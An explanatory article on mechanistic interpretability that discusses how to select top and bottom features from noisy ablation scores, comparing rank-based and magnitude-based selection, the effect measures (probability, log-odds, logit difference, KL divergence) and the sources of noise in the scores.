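# Ranks and Raw Magnitudes in Selecting Features by Noisy Ablation Effects

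## Ablation scores, and what top and bottom features are

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. One standard tool is ablation, in which researchers switch off one part of a language model, rerun the model on the same text, and record how much the output changes. That change is the part's score. A study may score thousands of parts, sort them, and closely examine only those with the highest and lowest scores.

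The scores are noisy and often come from few prompts (the texts given to the model). To find the most influential parts, a researcher can average each part's raw scores over the prompts and take the extremes, or rank the parts within each prompt, combine the ranks, and take the extremes of those. The two methods can pick different parts, and which one picks better depends on the kind of noise and how the researcher will use the list.

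### Features and how researchers ablate them

A feature here is any unit whose effect someone scores. It can be an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), an edge between two components, or an input variable. In much recent work it is a latent of a sparse autoencoder.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token by a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

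x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of one latent on this token, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The training penalises active latents, so nearly all the f values are zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. Many had a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ready-made dictionaries are now easy to get: *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release covering every layer of all ten models in Google's Gemma 3 family, although the team behind it has moved its own fundamental research away from such tools.

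Ablating a feature means replacing its activation with another value and rerunning the model. The replacement can be zero, the feature's mean over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the last option because a well-chosen second prompt differs from the first in only one fact. Zeroing a latent amounts to subtracting its strength times its direction from the model's activation. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, does this at one token, runs the later layers on the result, and measures the change in the model's next-token predictions.

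Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how zeroing individual latents changed a prediction by Gemma-2-9B. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns probability 0.349 to "Turkish". Zeroing latent 99439 at every position but the first raised the probability to 0.403. Zeroing latent 102779 instead raised it only to 0.353.

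Before the ablation, latent 102779 looked like a better candidate than latent 99439. A statistic based on how latents' activations vary with the output across ordinary prompts ranked it first of 39 and latent 99439 23rd. Zeroing latent 102779 also changed the activations four times as much, but the output hardly changed. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur, but it does explain why researchers intervene even though correlations are much easier to compute.

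### Supporting, suppressing and uninfluential features

The effect score is an output measure with the feature intact minus the same measure with the feature ablated. Here the measure is the probability of a token, though other scales can give different results. A positive score means that ablating the feature lowers the output, so the feature supports it, while a negative score means that the feature suppresses it. On the Turkish prompt, latent 99439 scores about −0.05 and latent 102779 about −0.004.

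Published papers do not share this convention. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, subtract the intact value from the ablated one, so a head that helps the right answer gets a negative score whenever the measure rises with preference for that answer. Marks and colleagues subtract in the same order, but their worked example measures preference for the *wrong* verb form, so a feature that helps the right answer gets a positive score. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) also subtracts in this order and gets positive scores for contributing features, because its target is the negative of an activation. Anyone comparing lists across papers has to check both the order of subtraction and the direction of the measure.

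With the sign fixed, a sorted list has three regions.

Top features are those with the most positive effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied latents tied to a single token. In all eight conditions, ablating such a latent lowered the token's logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) more than ablating matched control latents did.

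Bottom features, like latent 99439, are those with the most negative effects. They are as much a part of the computation as the top ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently hurt performance on a task, so disabling them improves it. They regard these "negative components" as an unsolved problem for judging an analysis, because a researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and misses all the harmful ones can appear to have explained 100% or more of the model's performance.

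The remaining features are uninfluential, with scores near zero, and fill the middle of a signed list. Many score exactly zero because they were already inactive, so ablating them changes nothing. A feature that is active elsewhere in the input can also score zero if the researcher ablates it only where it is inactive. In one task from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. An early version of the experiment ablated features only at the position where the model gives its answer, but 98 of the top 100 features were never active there because they act mostly on the names earlier in the sentence. Ablating each feature where it is active fixed the problem.

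People confuse suppressing features with uninfluential ones mostly because the meaning of "bottom" depends on the measure. Marks and colleagues keep features with a large *absolute* effect. Noël scores latents by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is never negative. In both rankings, the top features include supporters and suppressors, and the bottom features do nothing. Whether a feature supports or suppresses also depends on the output. Token probabilities sum to one, so a feature that lowers the probability of "Turkish" must raise that of some other token.

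### Why only the ends of the list get attention

Exact scoring takes one run of the model per feature per prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* counts nearly 600,000 latents to search in a small model, so scoring them all on a hundred prompts would take nearly 60 million runs. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates every feature's ablation effect at once from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

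Reading the results is even slower because a person must look at the texts on which each latent fires and decide what it responds to. Marks and colleagues say they set a high threshold for one grammar task to keep this work manageable. This left 86 nodes, which by themselves recovered only 0.21 of the model's performance.

The best reason to examine only the top and bottom features, beyond saving effort, is that a few features account for most of the effect. Across their grammar tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Most features in a long list have little influence, so a short selection from the ends can include most of the important ones if it is chosen well.

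The number of top-ranked components selected varies between papers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the top 50 latents in each of nine models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the top ten of 1,024 attention heads on each of nine tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of sweep exploratory because it is meant to suggest hypotheses for later experiments to confirm. Those experiments can show that a feature should not have been selected, but they are much less likely to recover one that the sweep missed.

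### True effects and estimates

A feature's score is specific to the prompt it was measured on. For latent 99439, Guo and colleagues repeated the ablation on two more prompts, one about Lebanon and Arabic and one about Italy and Italian. With the sign convention above, the three scores are −0.053, −0.014 and −0.007. The latent suppresses the answer on all three prompts, but the largest effect is about seven times the smallest.

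What researchers usually want is the true effect, meaning the average score over the whole distribution of prompts that represents the behaviour. Write Xᵢⱼ for the score of feature i on prompt j. The true effect is the expected value μᵢ = E[Xᵢⱼ], and the usual estimate is the sample mean over n prompts:

X̄ᵢ = (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₙ) / n

Méloux and colleagues frame the problem this way and point out that interpretability papers seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. Three statistical tools help with that.

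The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. For independently drawn prompts it is roughly the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The three scores above average −0.025 with a standard error of about 0.014, more than half the size of the estimate. (Guo and colleagues chose those prompts to span a range of starting probabilities, so this is only an illustration of the arithmetic.)

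The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without new data. A researcher draws n prompts with replacement from the existing n, so some appear more than once and others drop out, then repeats the whole analysis on that sample. Doing this many times shows how much the result varies.

The Jaccard index measures how much two selections overlap. It is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one, so two top-ten lists that share five features score 5/15, or 0.33. Méloux and colleagues selected a set of edges from each of 100 bootstrap datasets and found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 between the sets, across three models and three tasks. At that index, two sets of equal size share about seven in ten members. The index can be far lower when the selections come from different models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports 0.00585 between the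 top-ten heads of a dense and a sparse version of a model. That would be the average over nine tasks if the two lists shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

### Sorting a single list changes nothing

Magnitude-based selection computes the average X̄ᵢ for every feature and takes the features with the largest and smallest averages. Replacing these averages with ranks (1 for the largest, 2 for the next, and so on) removes no noise from the selection, because the ten features with the largest averages are exactly those ranked 1 to 10. If noise on one prompt put the wrong feature in the top ten, that feature stays there after ranking. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order of the averages.

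Selecting features by rank can give a different result from selecting by raw magnitude only because the ranking happens before the averaging. The researcher ranks all the features within each prompt, then averages each feature's ranks across prompts. The invented scores below show the difference, with each feature's rank within the prompt in brackets.

| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average score | Average rank |
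|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (1) | 0.01 (4) | 0.00 (4) | 0.203 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.10 (2) | 0.08 (1) | 0.09 (1) | 0.090 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.05 (3) | 0.04 (2) | 0.03 (2) | 0.040 | 2.33 |
| D | −0.02 (4) | 0.02 (3) | 0.01 (3) | 0.003 | 3.33 |

The order is A, B, C, D by average score and B, C, A, D by average rank. Feature A has the highest average score because of one prompt, where it scored 0.60. Ranking limits that prompt's influence, because A would also have ranked first on it with a score of 0.11.

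The cap helps if prompt 1 is a fluke, because B is then the better choice. But if a third of all prompts really behave like prompt 1, A has the largest true effect. Ranking will still not select it, however many prompts the researcher adds, because the average rank estimates a different quantity from the true effect. With only one prompt, the two procedures always give the same result.

The same logic applies to layers and models. Taking the top few features from each layer gives a different set than ranking all the layers' features together, because a layer with large scores can fill the whole combined list. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* ranks features separately for each model and task and never merges rankings across autoencoders.

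Ranking features within a prompt also requires a rule for ties, because most features are inactive and score exactly zero. One common rule gives tied features the average of their ranks. When a tie falls at the cutoff for selection, a researcher can include every tied feature, as that paper does for its top 100.

Unlike an average rank, an average score has a unit and a meaningful zero, so its sign separates supporters from suppressors. Feature D comes last in the table, but its average score is slightly above zero, and its rank doesn't distinguish it from a strong suppressor. A researcher who selects features by rank has to go back to the raw scores to tell supporters from suppressors.

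Magnitudes also allow comparisons between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ablates each model's top 50 latents one at a time and adds up the resulting increases in prediction error. The total is 5.504 nats per prediction for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.793 for Gemma-2-2B (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ranks would not show this sevenfold gap, because the top 50 latents hold places 1 to 50 in both models.

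## Probability, log-probability and logit as measures of effect

The scores so far have been changes in a token's probability. A researcher can also measure an ablation's effect as a change in the token's log-probability or its logit (the model's raw score for the token). The choice greatly affects averages over prompts but often doesn't change ranks within a prompt.

### How the scales relate

The softmax function turns the logit zₜ of each token t into a probability:

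pₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

A token with probability p has odds p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. (Statisticians call the log-odds "the logit", but here a logit is always the raw score.) The logit difference between a correct token a and a wrong token b is zₐ − z_b. Since the softmax denominator cancels, this equals log(pₐ/p_b), so a logit difference of x makes the correct token eˣ times as likely as the wrong one, as *Distilled Circuits* (2025) notes. If the model could output only those two tokens, the logit difference would be the log-odds of the correct token.

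Now write x for a token's log-odds. Its probability is the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the slope of that curve is

dp/dx = e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ)² = [1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)] × [e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ)] = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.50 and only 0.0099 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The table shows what happens when an ablation lowers the log-odds by exactly 1.

| Starting probability | Probability after ablation | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
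|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 23.1 percentage points | 0.620 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 1.7 percentage points | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.6 percentage points | 0.994 |

The last two rows differ even though the slope is the same at both starting points, because the slope changes over a step as large as 1. The curve gets steeper going down from 0.99 and flatter going down from 0.01.

Log-probability has slope 1 − p with respect to the logit, so it behaves almost like log-odds for low-probability tokens but hardly changes near certainty. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation and note that once the correct answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability barely rises even if the model could still become much more confident. They also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

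Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because of how a transformer, the standard language-model design, is built. Each component adds its output to a shared running total, and the logits are close to a linear function of that total. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name therefore adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever the remaining components do, but its effect on the probability is not fixed. This is an approximation, since the model rescales the total before computing logits and some components' outputs depend on those of earlier ones, but Heimersheim and Nanda say it works well in practice.

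### Averages of probability changes favour uncertain prompts

For small effects, the change in probability is about p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. So averaging raw probability changes over prompts weights each prompt's log-odds change by p(1 − p). A prompt at 50% gets 25 times the weight of a prompt at 99%. If a feature adds 1 to the log-odds on each of the three prompts in the table, the 50% prompt accounts for 91% of the feature's total effect on probability.

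This can reverse the order of two features. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the log-odds on the 50% prompt and nothing on the other two, while feature B adds nothing on the 50% prompt and 3 on each of the others. The average effect in log-odds is 0.33 for A and 2.0 for B. In probability, ablating A lowers the average over the three prompts by 7.7 percentage points. Ablating B lowers it by only 5.6, because the probabilities on its two prompts fall by 15.9 and 0.9 points. Magnitude-based selection would therefore pick B if effects are measured in log-odds and A if they are measured in probability.

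Part of the sevenfold spread in latent 99439's scores could also come from the slope of the curve rather than from the latent, because the latent's three prompts had different starting probabilities.

Some researchers divide each prompt's effect by a reference quantity to make prompts comparable. This changes the weights again, and it can badly distort the results when the divisor is small. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined an earlier measure that divides the change in the correct answer's probability by its probability on an altered prompt. That probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it magnified the gaps between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak. A normalised logit difference has a milder version of the problem. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filtered out prompt pairs with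 small divisors before averaging, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

### Within one prompt, the order is the same

Fix a prompt, and let p₀ be the token's probability with everything intact and pᵢ its probability with feature i ablated. On a scale g, the effect score of feature i is

g(p₀) − g(pᵢ)

Only the second term of the score g(p₀) − g(pᵢ) depends on the feature. If g is strictly increasing, a lower pᵢ gives a higher score, so the feature whose ablation leaves the lowest probability ranks first. Probability, log-probability and log-odds are all strictly increasing functions of p, so they rank the features within a prompt identically, including ties. They also agree on the sign of each score, because g(p₀) exceeds g(pᵢ) exactly when p₀ exceeds pᵢ.

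In the example above, all three scales rank A first on the 50% prompt and B first on the other two. They give different rankings only when the researcher averages magnitudes across prompts. A researcher who combines per-prompt ranks instead doesn't have to choose a scale, which is an advantage over averaging raw effects.

The proof covers only signed scores. Suppose the intact probability is 0.90. An ablation that lowers it to 0.80 has a larger absolute effect in probability than one that raises it to 0.97 (0.10 against 0.07), but a smaller one in log-odds (0.81 against 1.28).

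It also assumes exact arithmetic. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran a Qwen2.5 model in 16-bit precision and found that about 38% of its token probabilities rounded to zero. Features that give a rare token slightly different tiny probabilities would then tie when measured by probability but still differ when measured by logit.

A token's raw logit is not one of the three scales. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a token's raw logit is not a function of its probability and can rank features differently. It also leaves out any effect that works by changing the logits of competing tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a single logit back through the model, gives this omission as the reason its method misses a known group of suppressing heads.

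### Logit difference and KL divergence can change the order

Measures that involve other tokens are not functions of p either. One is the logit difference. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the intact model's whole next-token distribution and Q for the distribution after ablation, it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The invented case below has a single prompt whose correct answer is Mary and whose wrong answer is John.

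| | Mary | John | All other tokens | Effect on P(Mary) | Effect on logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | |
| A ablated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.072 |
| B ablated | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.035 |
| C ablated | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −1.79 | 0.412 |

Sorting by probability gives A, B, C, sorting by logit difference gives B, A, C, and sorting by KL divergence gives C, A, B. Feature A makes names in general more likely without favouring either one. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a feature does not belong to the mechanism that picks the right name, and they recommend logit difference partly because it removes such features. Someone studying why the model outputs a name at all would want to keep A. Ranking within prompts can't determine which measure to use, because each one captures a different effect.

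For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving a small effect cuts the score to about a quarter. Its gradient is zero at the intact model, where the divergence is at its minimum, so a simple attribution-patching estimate taken there is zero for every feature.

Rounding error also makes the tiny scores inaccurate. Yang and colleagues scored edges in GPT-2 models by KL divergence and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. In ordinary 32-bit precision, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were wrong in three settings. Nearly all the wrong scores were below about one millionth, and the top 1,000 edges stayed the same. In 16-bit precision on GPT-2 medium, however, only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits raised that share to 99.9%.

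### Floors, ceilings and missed suppressors

Probability lies between 0 and 1, so if the intact probability is p, the effect score must lie between p − 1 and p. On a prompt where the model gives the answer a probability of 0.99, a supporting feature can score up to 0.99, but a suppressing feature can't score below −0.01. Averaging over many such prompts makes even strong suppressors look uninfluential.

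Zhang and Nanda (2023) encountered the reverse of this problem. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier researchers had traced the task to a set of attention heads, two of which (10.7 and 11.10, numbered by layer and head) make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda used the reverse of ablation. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored one head's activation from the original prompt, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

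On the corrupted prompts, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a suppressing head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and the cutoff for detection was −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so the probability measure missed it, although both logit difference and KL divergence detected it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the answer had a probability of 0.13, and the probability measure detected both suppressing heads. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability measure detected neither head, but logit difference still showed the negative effects.

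Head 11.10 was missed partly because of the cutoff. Its score of −0.022 is well below the mean of 0.003, so a researcher who took the few lowest-scoring heads might have found it. But at a starting probability of 0.0005, any negative effect is so small that noise from other prompts could easily hide it in an average.

KL divergence was not a reliable substitute for logit difference. Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first two names with unrelated ones. Using logit difference, they found both suppressing heads and all three heads that directly promote the right name. Using KL divergence, they found the three promoting heads but neither suppressing head. Using probability, they found only one promoting head.

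The measure also affected where facts seemed to be processed. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring layers at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when measured by logit difference. The last token therefore seemed much more important than the middle ones only when the effect was measured by probability.

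These experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the ceiling probably affects much newer models more. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B-it puts nearly all its probability on one token at the start of an answer.

Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, hides even more. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated fifteen name-related latents in GPT-2, and the average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33 while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. At those averages, the right name's share of the two names' combined probability falls from 97.6% to 96.5%. The model favored the right name so strongly on most prompts that the ablation rarely changed its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a finished explanation, where it matters whether the model answers correctly, but advise against it in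 an exploratory sweep, because a component can look decisive merely by pushing the model over a threshold.

### What newer work uses

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and generally advised against probability. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda suggested computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. Later work has mostly followed this advice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, while noting that no choice is perfect and that the measure helps define the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition scored the same way, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the spread in logit difference between original and corrupted prompts the canonical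 statistic for this kind of analysis. This support is only partly independent, because Nanda co-wrote both sets of advice and *MIB* cites the first.

Researchers change the measure when a task doesn't have one right and one wrong token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option with the mean of all four options, because some components help the correct option by lowering the wrong ones.

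Effects are harder to measure on tasks with many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, a model must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with any number above 45. Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of the right years and subtracted those of the wrong ones. Unless the two groups are the same size, this measure changes when every logit rises by the same amount, even though the probabilities don't. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* uses the total probability of the right years minus that of the wrong ones, which avoids this problem but has a floor and a ceiling, as probability does. The logarithm of the ratio of the two total probabilities would avoid both problems.

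For answers longer than one token, *Beyond Patching* scores only the first token, so it can't separate two answers that begin with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and compares the totals.

KL divergence is still common when the question is about the whole output. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses logit difference for the name task and KL divergence for others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, ablated every feature on 20 prompts and used KL divergence to check their estimates of each feature's influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant that cannot exceed 0.693.

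### Is probability what matters to users?

A reasonable objection is that people who use a model see tokens drawn according to their probabilities, and few would notice if a token's probability tripled from 0.001% to 0.003%, although its log-odds would rise by 1.1. The average change in probability is the right measure of how often a feature changes the output. Under ordinary sampling, a fall of 8 percentage points means the token appears about 8 fewer times in every 100 draws. For this purpose, the extra weight on uncertain prompts is correct, because those are the prompts on which a small push changes the outcome.

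The argument for measuring effects in probability is strongest when a single prediction triggers an action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) studied a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent needs to use a tool. Removing the top 10 latents from the monitor for GPT-OSS changed the predicted probability by 0.431 on average and flipped 4 of 10 decisions. For Gemma, removing the top 50 changed it by 0.031 and flipped none. Ten cases per model is very few, but an operator of the monitor would clearly want to know how much the probability changed and whether the decision flipped.

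For longer answers the objection is weaker, since users don't experience the probability of one token either. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) shows that judging a model by the probabilities it assigns to pronouns can give a different result from judging the text it generates. The two methods are least likely to disagree when the preferred pronoun dominates the next-token distribution. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced models to start their answers with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. For Gemma4-31B-it, the share of correct answers barely changed with the choice of token, so an ablation could sharply lower the probability of that model's most likely first token without making its answers worse.

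Logit difference also has weaknesses. The researcher has to choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one, and can't tell from the score which of the two logits moved. An ablation that breaks the model pushes its output towards uniform, which shrinks the logit difference and makes the ablated feature appear to strongly support the right answer. On a corrupted prompt, where the wrong answer leads, the same damage raises the logit difference towards zero, which looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

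The logit difference has no ceiling, which can mislead too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained a search method to find the direction in a model's activations that best switches its answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task, changing the final activation along that one direction moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most such excesses disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding larger effects. Accuracy would not have shown the excess on any prompt where the answer had already switched.

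Some researchers use more than one scale. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for latents that mark differences between two language models and keeps a latent if the median difference exceeds either 0.1 in probability or 1 in log-probability. The first threshold catches large absolute differences, and the second catches rare words whose probability differs by more than a factor of e.

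## Sources of noise in ablation scores

A forward pass, one run of the model over a fixed text, involves no randomness. Ablating the same feature on the same prompt twice, with the same hardware and settings, gives the same score apart from small numerical error. The noise comes almost entirely from how the researcher sets up the measurement: the sample of prompts, the value that replaces the feature's activation, the token at which the ablation happens, and the use of gradients instead of real ablations. Studies that score whole generated answers have another source of noise, because models usually generate text by random sampling.

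### Numerical error

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a GPU, the order depends partly on the batch size, the number of prompts the model processes at once. Less precise number formats round more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which 32-bit precision stores almost exactly and the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds to 1.

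In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much a model's activations change when only the batch size changes. In 32-bit precision, at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the last prompt token stayed identical to the last bit in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Those in Gemma-3-4B typically moved by less than one part in a million. In bfloat16, the typical movement was between 0.5% and 1.3%, in no consistent direction. Noise of this size is unlikely to hide an important head, but it could hide a weak feature whose ablation barely changes the activation.

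Rounding can also shift every score on a prompt by the same amount, because all the scores share one intact run. If that run used a different batch size from the ablated runs, even an inactive feature gets a small nonzero score. Running the intact prompt at the same batch size as the ablated ones should remove most of this error.

### The sample of prompts

A feature matters more on some prompts than on others. This variation is real, not an error in the individual scores, but it adds noise when a researcher estimates the feature's effect over all prompts from only a few.

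In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how consistently the same units score highest across prompts. They selected the 10% of units with the highest gradient-based scores on each of 1,000 prompts per task, then calculated what share of each prompt's selection had appeared in at least half of the selections. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

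The models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons. Sparse autoencoder latents are very numerous, and each is active on few tokens, so their rankings probably vary more like those of neurons than those of heads and blocks. The stability of the larger units is less useful than it looks, because many of the same MLP blocks ranked highest for every task. The top-ranked sets for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

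Méloux and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects which edges are selected. They scored edges with EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between an original prompt and a corrupted one. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were the name task, Greater-Than, and subject–verb agreement, where the model continues a phrase like "The worker" with a singular or plural verb. For each dataset, they took the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores, then enlarged the set, up to 2,000 edges, until it connected the model's input to its output.

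Méloux and colleagues then varied the data in three ways and compared the selected sets. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets from the same generator, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The table gives the results for each task and model, except those for paraphrased prompts. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the selected edges alone give a different prediction from the full model.

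| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
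| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The set in the last row had only one edge, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The GPT-2 results also formed several clusters, which suggests that the method switched between a few alternative sets instead of varying smoothly around one.

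### Why the bootstrap gave the lowest overlap

Oddly, the bootstrap came out worst. Two bootstrap samples draw on the same original prompts, which makes them more alike, while two new datasets may share none. Repeated prompts make a bootstrap sample less varied, but for an average score the two effects cancel almost exactly, so the average over a bootstrap sample of n prompts varies about as much as the average over n new ones. If the datasets were the same size and equally varied, the two Jaccard figures should have been similar.

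The original datasets are a more likely cause than the resampling. On the name task, Méloux and colleagues took their original prompts from one earlier paper and their generator from another. For Llama Instruct, edges selected from the original dataset without resampling had an error of 0.69, the same as the bootstrap average, while the generated datasets gave 0.22. The selections from the original dataset also contained only about seven edges, and replacing one edge in seven lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75.

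This doesn't explain Greater-Than, where the errors were similar but the bootstrap overlap was much lower. Larger generated datasets would produce that pattern, since averages over more prompts vary less. Paraphrases probably scored high because rewording a prompt changes less than replacing it. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement, for which Méloux and colleagues made no paraphrases.

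Méloux and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to the data sample. That seems right for these datasets, but the 0.561 figure comes from one family of gradient-based methods on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so it is not a general estimate of how unstable ablation rankings are.

They also recommend routinely reporting the average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling. These averages are hard to compare between lists of different lengths because replacing one feature lowers the index more in a short list: from 1 to 0.82 in a top-ten list, but only to 0.98 in a top-100 list.

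### The replacement value

Zero ablation removes a feature's entire contribution, while mean ablation keeps its average contribution and removes only the variation from prompt to prompt. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on it, zeroing the head can do a lot of damage while mean ablation does almost none. The two scores estimate different true effects, so adding prompts will not make them agree.

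*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) includes a case where the most influential heads differ between zero ablation and mean ablation. It studies heads that carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Some of these heads, the "writers", support the answer, and others, the "cancellers", suppress it. In one experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, zeroing the writers lowered the measured output by 0.248 nats and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.288, so the cancellers had the larger absolute effect. Under mean ablation on the same 500 prompts, the writers had the larger effect, at 0.343 compared with 0.290 for the cancellers.

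The gaps between the two groups are small compared with their confidence intervals, so that reversal could be due to chance. The result for the function-vector heads as a whole is clearer. Zeroing them changed the output by +0.002 (95% interval −0.068 to +0.071), which makes them look uninfluential. Replacing them with their means changed it by −0.172 (−0.266 to −0.077), which makes them look clearly supportive.

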